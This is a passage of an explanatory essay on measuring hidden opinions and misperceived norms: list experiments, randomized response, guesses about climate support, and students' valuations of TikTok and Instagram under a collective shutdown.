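where π is the true share of supporters, V is the variance of the number of harmless items people agree with, and C is the covariance between that number and support for the leader. In past studies V averaged 0.75 and C 0.025. This gives (0.25 + 3 + 0.1) / 1,999, and a standard error of 4.1 points.

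Here the list is better, with a total error of 4.1 points against 10.1 for the direct question. But if people overstated their support by only 3 points, the direct question would be better, with a total error of about 3.2 points. According to the errata, the list becomes preferable when the bias exceeds 3.9 points in a sample of 2,000, or 5.6 points in a sample of 1,000.

To prove that people misreport, a researcher has to distinguish the gap from chance, which takes a larger bias or a larger sample. With 1,000 people, the bias must exceed 16 points for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Of the 264 experiments, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on the direct question and to detect misreporting reliably.

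Comparing groups is harder still. Blair and colleagues calculate that in a sample of 2,000, two groups must differ by more than 20 points for a list experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the Chinese surveys, estimated support for Xi was about 20 points higher among the Han majority than among minorities, and the researchers inferred that minorities were more afraid to criticize him openly. But minorities made up only about a tenth of the samples, so the estimated difference is very uncertain.

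These calculations assume that the list has no bias. If undercounting lowered the Russian estimates by 20 points, the lists had a total error of more than 20 points, and the direct question was more accurate unless its error was at least that large. A larger sample would not have removed the bias, because it reduces only the noise. Subtracting the gap found in a placebo experiment can remove the bias, but it adds the noise of a second list.

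### Errors that cancel, and estimates below zero

Even a large and accurate list experiment can miss misreporting if different groups hide opposite views. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (Hatz and Randahl, 2024) gives the example of claims that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. Democrats who believe the claims may be embarrassed to admit it, while Republicans who doubt them may be reluctant to say so.

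Suppose that 200 of 1,000 Democrats believe the claims but only 100 admit it, and that 600 of 1,000 Republicans believe them but 700 say they do. When asked directly, 800 of the 2,000 people, or 40 percent, say they believe the claims. A list experiment that everyone answers honestly also gives 40 percent, on average. A researcher who sees no gap might conclude that nobody lied, although 200 people did.

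In simulations, Hatz and Randahl found that errors in opposite directions could also make a sound list experiment look faulty. One common test assumes that nobody falsely claims the supposedly embarrassing view, but the 100 Republicans in the example do. They suggest deciding in advance which groups might hide which view, and analyzing those groups separately. This requires large samples, and Hatz and Randahl acknowledge that no list experiment has yet shown errors in opposite directions with the usual statistical confidence.

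Some list estimates are impossible, like the negative ones for partner violence in rural Ethiopia. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 Spaniards online how many groups they felt antipathy toward. The control list named labor unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. Among left-wing respondents, 5 percent admitted antipathy toward immigrants when asked directly, but the list estimate was minus 11 percent, because those who saw five groups reported disliking fewer of them, on average, than those who saw four.

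Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-wing respondents gave very low numbers to make clear that they did not dislike immigrants, leaving out drug dealers or gamblers whom they did dislike. If people had simply undercounted the longer list, the estimate should have been lowered in every group, but among centrist and right-wing respondents the list estimate was about 8 points above the direct one. The negative estimate for left-wing respondents could still be due to chance, as it is significant only at the 90 percent level. If this explanation is right, a placebo experiment would not have revealed the problem, because nobody needs to distance themselves from a harmless item.

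### Randomized response and the crosswise model

Randomized response is another way to hide individual answers. In one form, each person privately rolls a die that determines whether they answer the sensitive question or a harmless one. The researcher then uses the known odds to estimate the share who said yes to the sensitive question. Rinken and colleagues note that the procedure can confuse or irritate people.

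In the crosswise model, people consider a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born between January and March, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies and found that it generally produced higher estimates of sensitive behavior than direct questions. In most of the studies, researchers assumed that higher estimates were more accurate, and only ten studies checked the results against true rates. Random answers would also raise estimates of rare behavior, because they pull estimates toward 50 percent in the crosswise model too.

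All these methods protect privacy by adding noise. Blair and colleagues suggest that when people mainly worry about the interviewer, it may be better to let them fill in a secret ballot, or listen to recorded questions through headphones and answer on their own. These alternatives add no noise but may not reassure someone who fears the state, since officials who obtained the data could often still link answers to names.

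## Support for climate action: do guesses about others reveal a misperceived norm?

Researchers use list experiments and secret ballots to find out what people privately think. To show that people misjudge one another, they also have to ask people to guess what others think, and those guesses can be misleading even when everyone answers honestly.

One of the largest sets of such guesses comes from the Gallup World Poll. In 2021 and 2022, its interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would be willing to give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 percent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43 of 100 other respondents in their country would be willing. The perception gap was therefore minus 26 percentage points, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

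These figures fit even the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance, since most people were willing and the average person thought most others were not. The researchers who ran the survey argued that this misperception could hold back climate action, because people are more willing to contribute to a common cause when they expect others to. People whose guess was 1 percentage point higher were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing themselves. If the higher guesses caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the share of willing people by about 12 points (26 × 0.46). But false consensus would produce the same pattern, because willing people would assume that others are like them.

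The size of the gap also depends on how many of the 69 percent who said they would give up 1 percent of their income meant it. Saying yes did not commit them to paying, and if some did so to seem generous to the interviewer, people's guesses about others were more accurate than they appear. Two checks in the United States are mildly reassuring. An online survey without an interviewer found about the same level of willingness as the telephone poll. And when people could divide money between themselves and a climate charity, those who had said yes gave 43 percent more than those who had not. Neither check shows that 69 percent would pay every month.

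The survey asked about a norm in the usual sense, and 86 percent said that people in their country should try to fight global warming. But it didn't ask respondents to guess that figure, so the famous gap between guesses and actual answers concerns what others would give, not what they think is right.

### Paying people for their guesses

Gallup did not pay for accurate guesses, and someone with nothing at stake may name the first number that comes to mind. Economists often offer money to prevent this. The simplest scheme is a prize for the closest guess, as in the Riyadh hotel. It is easy to explain, but it makes participants compete with each other. A man who expects most of the others to write down 20 might guess 23, even if he thinks 20 is a little more likely, because he would have fewer rivals near that number.

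Under a quadratic scoring rule, everyone is competing only against the truth. The payment falls with the square of the error, for example

payment = $10 × [1 − (*g* − *t*)²]

where *g* is the guess and *t* is the true share, both written as fractions. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70 percent chance that 85 percent of her neighbors support a carbon tax, and a 30 percent chance that only 35 percent do. Her average payment is then

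If she guesses 85 percent: $10 × [1 − 0.3 × 0.50²] = $9.25

If she guesses 70 percent: $10 × [1 − 0.7 × 0.15² − 0.3 × 0.35²] ≈ $9.48

Guessing 70 percent earns her the most on average, since that is the mean of what she believes (0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 35). But if the researchers offered a prize to anyone within 5 points of the truth, she should guess 85 percent. If 85 percent were correct, the same beliefs would make her look 15 points too pessimistic under the first scheme and perfectly informed under the second.

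The rule also gives her only a weak incentive, since guessing 85 would cost her just 23 cents on average. If she dislikes risk, she will guess somewhat below 70 to avoid a large loss in case the low figure is right.

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a different payment method for measuring what people regard as the norm. Participants read about an action, such as a well-paid person giving nothing to fight global warming, and rate it on a scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn money if their rating matches the one that most other participants chose. No one needs to know a true share, because participants are trying to coordinate on a shared view of what people approve of.

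This also limits what the game can measure. If everyone privately thinks it is fine to give nothing but believes that others condemn it, they will all answer "inappropriate" and collect the money. The game would correctly measure the perceived norm, but only a separate, private question could reveal that nobody personally agreed with it.

Paying people for accurate guesses gives them a reason to think for a moment and report what they believe, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. It also rewards them for predicting how others answered the survey, so someone who thinks that people exaggerate their generosity will earn more by predicting the exaggerated answers.

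Paying people for accurate guesses may make little difference in practice. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured beliefs about other people and found that paid guesses were not systematically more accurate than unpaid ones. This suggests that carelessness is not the main reason people guess wrong, though the comparison is imperfect because the paid and unpaid studies covered different topics.

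### The pull toward the middle

A more serious objection is that uncertain people guess too low about any large majority, whatever the subject. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, explain why this can be sensible. Someone asked what share of Americans are of Cambodian descent may hardly have met any. But they know that small groups are easy to overlook and that most groups people ask about are larger, so they guess higher than their experience suggests. The true figure is around 0.07 percent, so almost any cautious guess will be too high. For a very large group, the same caution produces a guess that is too low.

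Landy and colleagues put this into a formula. They assume that people judge proportions by their odds, so that 80 percent is four to one, and that they think about odds on a logarithmic scale. A person's guess *g* is then a compromise between the true share *p* and a middle value *m*, which is what they would expect if they knew nothing about the group in question:

ln[*g* / (1 − *g*)] = *w* · ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + (1 − *w*) · ln[*m* / (1 − *m*)]

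The weight *w* is 1 for someone who relies entirely on accurate information and 0 for someone who has none. If the middle value is 50 percent, the last term is zero.

For the Saudi husbands, *p* was 87 percent, and ln(0.87 / 0.13) is about 1.90. A weight of 0.28 shrinks this to 0.53, which converts back to a guess of 63 percent, the average guess in Riyadh. The weight was chosen to fit that average, so the match proves nothing by itself. But it does show that uncertainty alone could have produced the entire gap, even if the men had no false ideas about their neighbors' views on women.

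The general pattern is well supported. Landy and colleagues reanalyzed a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the shares of immigrants, Muslims, Christians, voters and other groups. In 95 of 98 cases, the average guess was too high for a small group or too low for a large one. The guesses typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but from the formula's predictions by only about 6.

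People in every country overestimated its share of immigrants, but most of their guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. Commentators had blamed the overestimates on fear or the media.

Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found that people make the same errors about groups that nobody fears or campaigns for, such as Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

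It matters when the pull occurs. People may have an accurate impression of those around them and distort it only when a survey makes them name a number. In that case, a husband who wrote down 19 out of 29 may still have acted on the sense that nearly everyone approved. Or he may have been unsure and given 19 as his best guess. Then learning the true number could change what he did, even though his error was not specific to women's work. So correcting people's guesses may still be useful if the objection is right, but a low guess is poor evidence that something in society, such as silence or intimidation, has kept the majority from knowing it is one.

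### The formula and the Saudi students

If the husbands' gap came from a general pull toward 50 percent, Saudis should overestimate small minorities just as strongly. Alkhuzam and colleagues' survey of students in Riyadh provides a rough test. The table compares the students' average guesses about male students with the formula's predictions using the husbands' weight of 0.28.

| Statement | Men on the pro-work side | Predicted guess | Average guess |
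|---|---|---|---|
| Family life suffers when the mother has a full-time job | 14% | 38% | 20% |
| A preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works | 24% | 42% | 29% |
| A working mother can have just as warm a relationship with her children | 55% | 51% | 63% |
| Men should have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 41% | 47% | 20% |

The formula predicts poorly. For guesses about female students, it is right on one of the four statements and off by 7 to 21 points on the others.

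A weight of 0.76 would fit the first two statements much better, giving 20 and 29 percent, exactly what the students guessed. But with that weight, the husbands should have guessed that 81 percent supported women's right to work. Their guess was 18 points lower, so most of the gap in Riyadh would need some other explanation. The comparison is loose, because students may know their classmates' views better than husbands know their neighbors', though it would be a little surprising if the students were so much surer.

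If the middle value is 50 percent, no weight can explain the last two rows, because a pull toward the middle cannot move a guess from 41 percent down to 20 or from 55 up to 63. The students seem to have had a specific, mistaken belief that their male classmates wanted to reserve scarce jobs for men.

### Guesses on the wrong side of half

The climate figures pose the same difficulty for the formula. Uncertainty could pull a guess about a 69 percent majority down toward 50 percent, but not below that, to 43 percent.

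Americans' guesses are even further off. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country supported several climate policies or worried about climate change. National polls put the true figures between 66 and 80 percent, but the average guesses ranged from 37 to 43 percent. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but even Democrats thought supporters were a minority.

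The formula can still hold if people start from a middle value below 50 percent. Landy and colleagues point out that the average of all possible proportions must be 50 percent, because each group's share and the share of everyone outside it add up to 100 percent. But they add that in real life people may hear mostly about minorities.

A study of donations suggests what a lower middle value could look like. Kevin Tiede and colleagues at the University of Erfurt ran five experiments with about 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, 37 percent of participants said they were willing to donate 1 percent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and 4 percent did so when given the chance. On average, participants guessed that 34 percent of the others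 had said they were willing and that 23 percent had donated.

People were nearly right about what others said but greatly overestimated what others did. At least for donations, this weakens the case that pessimism about others keeps people from acting. A participant who would have given if enough others did was, if anything, too optimistic about others.

Tiede and colleagues attribute both errors to the general difficulty of estimating proportions. In another of their surveys, people guessed how many others supported each of eight climate policies and how many practiced various climate-friendly behaviors. They guessed too low for the popular policies and common behaviors, and too high for the unpopular policies and rare behaviors.

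The two guesses about WWF fit the formula with a weight of 0.21 and a middle value of 33 percent. A formula with two adjustable values can fit almost any two guesses, so a better test is whether the same values predict guesses in other surveys.

| What people guessed | True share | Predicted guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of income (125 countries) | 69% | 40% | 43% |
| Support renewable energy on public land (US) | 80% | 43% | 43% |
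| Support a carbon tax (US) | 67% | 40% | 37% |
| Support a Green New Deal (US) | 66% | 40% | 38% |
| Worry about climate change (US) | 66% | 40% | 43% |

All the predictions are within about 3 points, but the true shares are similar, so predicting 40 percent every time would have done about as well. Still, the guesses are what one would expect from people who have little idea of the answer and start from about a third.

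The formula cannot explain why the middle value is as low as a third, and the dispute depends on the reason. People may have learned that only a minority of the public does anything demanding for any cause, and apply that to the climate. That would be ordinary estimation with a sensible starting point. Or they may have formed a false impression that people who care about the climate are a minority, perhaps from news coverage or from politicians who behave as if this were true. In that case, the low middle value is itself the misperceived norm.

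### Errors that begin before the survey

In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a reply to *Quirks of cognition*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) accept that uncertainty affects guesses but argue that part of the error arises before anyone asks people for a number, because people notice and remember rare things more. In their experiments, participants saw sets of Black and White faces and estimated the share of each. When 45 percent of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50 percent. A pull toward a middle value could produce this only if people already expected more than half of the faces to be Black, which would be odd in a country where Black people are a minority.

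Kardosh and Sklar also report that when either group made up a quarter of the faces, participants overestimated Black faces more than White ones. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had already disputed what this difference shows about social groups. They pointed out that the finding rested on a single experiment, and that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Kardosh and Sklar cite a later replication of the finding. The dispute does not affect their first finding, about estimates above 50 percent.

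If people notice rare opinions the way they notice rare faces, a few vocal opponents of climate policy could make opposition seem common. The low guesses about support would then reflect a mistaken impression of society that people actually hold. This is plausible, but participants in these experiments did not judge opinions, and most people's views on a carbon tax are not visible.

Bursztyn and Yang also argue that misperceptions are more than measurement error. If guesses were simply pulled toward the middle of the scale, they should be most accurate when the truth lies near the middle, but the review found no such tendency. Most groups erred mainly in one direction. For almost half of the beliefs, at least two and a half times as many people guessed on one side of the truth as on the other.

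That second point is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because a pull toward the middle shifts nearly everyone's guess the same way, while random noise would spread guesses evenly around the truth. The review does report that the lopsidedness was mostly unrelated to where the truth lay on the scale, which the formula would not predict. But in the few studies that asked about confidence, more confident people were also more accurate, as one would expect if uncertainty causes much of the error.

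Bursztyn and Yang also raise the possibility that, on stigmatized subjects, people's guesses about others may be closer to the truth than what those others say about themselves. In that case, people could have known that the 69 percent was inflated and reasonably guessed a lower figure, 43 percent.

### Eleven countries and a correction that did little

In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) studied guesses about other people's beliefs rather than their willingness to make sacrifices. They surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries in September and October 2022. Participants estimated what percentage of their fellow citizens would choose each of five answers, with the percentages adding up to 100: humans are mainly responsible for climate change, humans are partly responsible, the climate is changing but humans are not responsible, the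 climate is not changing, and "don't know."

In every country, people underestimated how many others thought humans were at least partly responsible for climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Brazil also had the largest share of people who held this belief, at 88 percent, and Indonesia the smallest, at 71 percent, so the average guesses were about 67 percent in Brazil and 64 percent in Indonesia. The actual shares differed by 17 points but the average guesses by only 3 or 4, as we would expect if guesses are pulled toward the middle.

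Errors about the separate views support the same conclusion. People in Brazil, where 55 percent thought humans were mainly responsible for climate change, guessed 12 points too low, while people in China, where about 23 percent thought so, guessed 17 points too high. In every country, people overestimated the small share who thought the climate was not changing, by 6 to 11 points.

The response format probably contributed. A participant with no idea might assign 20 percent to each of the five views, and so 40 percent to the two in which humans contribute to climate change. If the survey had just asked what percentage of people think humans contribute, the same participant might have said 50. So an uninformed participant's guess depends partly on how many response options the researchers provide.

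The size of the gap also depends on the question. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), Powdthavee and Geiger reanalyzed the data from the 125 countries, mainly to see whether language models could predict the guesses. Indonesia had the smallest gap on the causes of climate change, but people there underestimated others' willingness to give money by 36.5 points, one of the larger gaps in the world. It therefore makes little sense to say how well Indonesians know one another's views on climate without specifying which view.

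Geiger and colleagues then showed a random half of their participants the true figures for their country. Among people who themselves thought humans at least partly responsible for climate change, this very slightly increased willingness to express their opinion to strangers, by 0.05 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.11). The information did not change their willingness to alter how they lived, their support for government action, or their confidence that their country could help prevent the harm.

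One possible reason is that they had not believed the figures. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with 219 Brazilians and asked for a second guess at the end. Those who had seen the true figure, 88 percent, guessed 73 percent on average, compared with 64 percent for the rest. So the information moved their beliefs, but less than halfway to the truth.

A better explanation may be that most participants already thought they were in the majority, so there was no pluralistic ignorance, strictly defined, to correct. Someone who thought 67 percent of Brazilians agreed with them gains no new reason to speak up by learning that 88 percent do.

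Tiede and colleagues tested a correction where there was more to correct. They told some participants that 68 percent of people were willing to donate to WWF, and others that 4 percent had actually donated. According to the abstract of their preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, the corrections partly affected how willing people said they were to donate, but not what they donated. Milligan reports that only the 68 percent figure made people more willing. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* says willingness did not rise, which seems to be a simplification.

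Donations should have gone up if willing people had been holding back only because they thought they were alone. But 1 percent of household income is a lot to give on the spot, during an online survey, to a charity someone else chose. Unlike the Saudi husbands' decision, a private donation is not visible to others, so it is also a poor test for fear of disapproval. A Stanford researcher who was not involved in the study told Milligan that information about others might have more effect on visible behavior, such as protesting or giving up meat.

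### How often corrections change behavior

Bursztyn and Yang compared experiments like these with a standard measure called the persuasion rate. In simplified form, where everyone in the treatment group gets the information and no one in the control group does, it is

*f* = 100 × (*y*₁ − *y*₀) / (1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*₁ is the share of informed people who take some action and *y*₀ is the share who take it without the information. The rate estimates how many of every 100 people who would not otherwise have acted did so because of the information. For the sign-ups in the Riyadh hotel, it was 100 × (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11 percent.

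That is a fairly strong result by the review's standards. Persuasion rates ranged from about zero to 50 percent, and only about a third of the studies exceeded 10 percent. Most of those measured behavior, or only intentions, immediately after giving the information. Studies that waited often found effects close to zero. For example, one experiment that corrected beliefs about immigrants and measured the result at once had a rate of 23 percent, while one about Italian politicians measured it more than a week later and had a rate of 0.4 percent.

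We cannot conclude from the review that the effects fade. Hardly any of the studies measured the same people's behavior both early and late, and those with later measurements were more often about politics, where people may be harder to influence. The Riyadh study is an exception to the pattern, because the husbands' reports still showed an effect on job applications months later.

Beliefs were easier to change. In about 40 percent of the studies that could measure the change, the information moved people's guesses at least halfway to the truth. Bursztyn and Yang suggest that people may accept a correction and then rely on another belief that supports the same behavior. For example, someone who learns that immigrants commit fewer crimes than expected may start to worry about jobs instead.

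A simpler explanation may be that many of the original errors were only cautious guesses. Suppose a man privately supports a carbon tax and has never hidden it. When a researcher asks him what percentage of others agree, he has no idea and guesses 40. She tells him it is 67. He will give a better answer next time, but his earlier guess had never influenced anything he did.

### Control questions

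Researchers could separate a misperceived norm from ordinary estimation error by asking the same people, in the same format, about things that involve no norm. YouGov did something similar in 2025, when it asked 3,906 Americans to estimate how many people own pets or cars, as well as how many are transgender or own guns.

Suppose that 69 percent of a country would pay to fight global warming and that 69 percent own a car. If people guess 43 percent for both, they underestimate climate support no more than they underestimate car ownership. If they guess 43 percent for climate support but 60 percent for car ownership, they underestimate climate support by 17 points more, and that difference still needs an explanation.

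However, people may guess better about cars simply because cars, unlike opinions, are easy to see. A fairer control would be an equally invisible preference that nobody feels pressure to hide, such as whether people like to sleep with the window open. Researchers should also include a demanding act unrelated to the climate. If people guess that just as few others would give 1 percent of their income to local hospitals, they are probably pessimistic about generosity in general.

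Reversing the question would help show what a low guess means. Half the participants could guess how many people are willing to pay, and the other half how many are not. If people really believe that 40 percent are willing, the second group should guess that about 60 percent are unwilling. But with a middle value of 33 percent and a weight of 0.21, the formula predicts guesses of 40 percent willing and 33 percent unwilling, which add up to only 73 percent. Guesses like that would suggest that people name a lowish number for whatever group they are asked about, and have no settled belief that the majority is against them. Bursztyn and Yang mention one study that asked about both high and low education among immigrants. Most people underestimated immigrants' education either way, so in that case the misperception was real.

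Norms with support close to the middle value are also useful, because the pull toward that value should produce almost no error in guesses about them. The pull should therefore explain little of the error in the Saudi students' low guess about scarce jobs. If researchers asked about norms with true support ranging from 5 to 95 percent, they could estimate the weight and the middle value for each group of respondents, and then see which norms people misjudge by more than the formula predicts.

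In an information treatment, the comparison group could learn the answer to one of these control questions, such as how many people sleep with the window open. If only the group that learned about the norm behaved differently, the researchers could rule out that simply being corrected caused the difference.

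## Social media: using a product one wishes did not exist

People can also go along with something they dislike without misjudging what others do or think. A student might be happier if nobody at her university used Instagram, but use it because her friends make their plans there. She is right that they use it, and she may also be right that many of them feel as she does. She conforms because she would lose too much by leaving alone.

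In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to measure how many American students use social media products they wish did not exist. They define a product market trap as a situation in which someone uses a product because others do, but would be better off if nobody did.

### The price of leaving alone

In July 2023 the researchers surveyed students through College Pulse, which recruits students for online research. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users. A second round that August and September covered 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users, plus a comparison group of 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps.

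Users first considered deactivating their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They chose between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given payment. The researchers then raised or lowered the offer until they had narrowed the smallest payment each user would accept to a $20 range.

To give students a reason to answer truthfully, the researchers said they would select one student from each university and have a computer draw a payment. If the payment was above the student's price, the student would deactivate and receive the full payment. Otherwise nothing would happen. Suppose a student's real price is $50. If she asks for $100 and the computer draws $80, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she asks for $20 and the computer draws $30, she has to deactivate for $30, which is less than the account is worth to her. So she does best by giving her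 real price. The researchers also said they would check profiles and ask for screenshots of app use.

On average, users asked for $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram, and about nine in ten wanted at least some payment. By the usual economic measure, then, both platforms make nearly all of their users better off.

### A choice for the whole university

The researchers next told users about a larger study, which would go ahead at a university if they recruited more than two-thirds of its students. In one version, they would offer every participating student money to deactivate their account. With this version in mind, users asked for less money to deactivate, presumably because they expected fewer fellow students to be on the platform.

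In the other version, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all participating students, including the decider, would deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the decider would not have to worry about harming them.

Students first made this choice with no payment to themselves for either option. Those who chose the shutdown then said whether they would still choose it if offered up to $200 to keep the platform. Those who chose to keep the platform said how much they would need to be paid to accept a shutdown. A decider who went back to the app early would end the shutdown for everyone and lose any payment.

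When no money was involved, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users chose the shutdown. In the 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, which used a slightly different sample, the figures were 64 and 48 percent. In the table, a negative amount means users would give up money to have everyone leave.

| Users' answers | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
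| Average payment to leave if other students had offers too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average payment for everyone to leave | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Would prefer to live in a world without it | 33% | 57% | 5% |

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The spread of answers that Bursztyn and colleagues report implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −$34 to −$14 for TikTok's average. The interval for Instagram is about −$20 to $7, so its users may on average have been slightly better off with it.

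The last row also complicates the idea that people wish these products did not exist. Most TikTok users chose a four-week shutdown at their university, but only a third preferred a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted only a temporary break that their friends would take too. Instagram users were more likely to prefer a world without the platform than to choose the shutdown. The two kinds of answer were strongly correlated, but the results depended on which question researchers asked.

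### Why use overstates approval

Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a platform is worth to someone who uses it when a share *X* of other people do, and *u*(0, *X*) what it is worth to someone who does not use it. If nobody uses it, both its benefits and its harms are zero, so *u*(0, 0) = 0. Then

Price to leave alone = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

Value of the platform's existence = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = *u*(1, *X*)

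Economists usually assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it. In that case *u*(0, *X*) is zero and the two measures are equal. But if being left out is unpleasant, *u*(0, *X*) is negative, and the price to leave while others stay is too high by that amount.

For TikTok, the averages imply that *u*(0, *X*) is −24 − 55, or −$79, meaning that users expected being without TikTok while everyone else had it to be $79 worse than nobody having it. Similarly, students who didn't use TikTok would have given up an average of $65 to have everyone else leave.

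Use is a misleading measure of approval because people will use a platform whenever they prefer it to being left out, even if they dislike both. Treating heavy use of a social network or an AI system as approval assumes that people could quit alone without being put at a disadvantage.

Adding the average from the version in which other students also had offers gives a rough picture of the choice that TikTok users faced.

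| | Other students use TikTok | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| The student does not | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, the student is better off using TikTok. But when everyone reasons this way, they all end up at −$24 instead of zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The table simplifies by using averages for students who differed widely and by ignoring that some of the others would have turned down the money and stayed.

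Oddly, users valued TikTok most when their fellow students were leaving it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some users may enjoy being among the few with access, while others may use TikTok for information and dislike the socializing.

### Whether the students meant it

The shutdown never happened because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. This is unsurprising, since College Pulse's panel included on average only 7 percent of the undergraduates at the sampled universities. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions, which made the larger study sound likely, may have come close to deception.

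Students seem to have believed to some extent that the study might go ahead. In the Instagram survey, they put the chance of recruiting enough people at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platform any more highly. But even if the study had gone ahead, each student had only a tiny chance of being the one to decide, so someone who wanted to express a low opinion of social media could do so at almost no expected cost.

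The range of possible answers also differed, since users could give a negative price for a shutdown but not for leaving alone, which anyone can do for free. To see how much this mattered, Bursztyn and colleagues assumed that everyone who wanted no payment to leave alone would have paid $210 to do so. The average price to leave alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. The difference in range also cannot explain why 60 percent of TikTok users chose the shutdown, because they made that choice before any money was involved.

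A more serious possibility is that students disliked technology companies or were tired of seeing people on their phones. The researchers included maps apps for this reason, since people who don't use them aren't left out socially. Maps users still wanted to be paid $17 on average to accept a shutdown, so the question's wording does not automatically produce negative values.

However, this was $32 less than they wanted for quitting alone. Something other than the fear of missing out must account for most of that drop, and it may have affected the social media results too. Instagram's drop was $53, or $21 more. Adding the $32 back makes the average value of each platform's existence positive, at about $26 for Instagram and $8 for TikTok. When students ranked three outcomes, a quarter of Maps users put everyone quitting maps apps first, while 40 percent of TikTok users and 49 percent of Instagram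 users put everyone quitting those platforms first.

Adding back the full $32 probably goes too far. A student who is tired of seeing people on their phones has a real reason to want Instagram gone, even if it has nothing to do with being left out. The comparison with TikTok is also less exact, because the researchers surveyed its users a month earlier. But the comparison does show that the negative average is less certain than the finding that people want much less money to accept a shutdown than to leave on their own.

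Users might also have wanted TikTok gone so that their friends would gather on a different app. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people's valuations of other social apps rose more under a collective TikTok ban than when they alone deactivated TikTok. In the earlier study, students who used only TikTok or only Instagram gave their platform an even more negative value than the others did, which counts against this explanation. But there were only 6 such students in the TikTok survey and 17 in the Instagram survey.

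### Who took part

Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to give their account names and take part. Those who refused may well have been the most attached to the platforms. In the Instagram survey, 39 percent of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent in the main analysis. Weighting the two groups by size puts the overall share at roughly 47 percent, which is still large.

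All the participants were American college students, and nearly three-quarters of the users were women. They answered during the summer break, when it was harder to see friends in person and social media may have been more valuable. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, expect similar effects in other groups, though probably of different sizes. They note that older adults may worry less about missing out.

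The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, which could keep someone on the app even if none of their friends used it.

### Why learning what others think might not help

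The Saudi husbands may have feared disapproval, and learning their neighbors' views could ease that fear. A student who leaves TikTok, however, mainly loses touch with what her friends are watching and talking about. Learning that 60 percent of users would choose a shutdown would not change that, because her friends would still be on the app.

The researchers did not ask students how many others they thought would choose a shutdown, so some may have wrongly believed that they were unusual in wanting one. Correcting that belief could make it easier for students to suggest leaving together. But if the averages in the table are right, each student would then be tempted to go back, so the group would need a way to enforce the agreement. In their 2026 policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students could agree on hours without social media. Some of these researchers have also founded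 a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to take breaks together.

Hearing from people who have left TikTok might be more useful. Among users who preferred a world without TikTok, 35 percent mentioned missing out when asked how they would feel if they alone left it, 33 percent said they would not much mind, and 17 percent expected to benefit. If people exaggerate how bad it would be to leave, those who have left could persuade some of them to try.

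### Clicking on posts one would rather not see

People can also be dissatisfied with their own use of social media for reasons that have little to do with whether others use it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for people with the posts they said they wanted. This comparison measures the gap between what people click on and what they say they prefer, rather than the wish that everyone would stop, which the students' choice of a shutdown measures.

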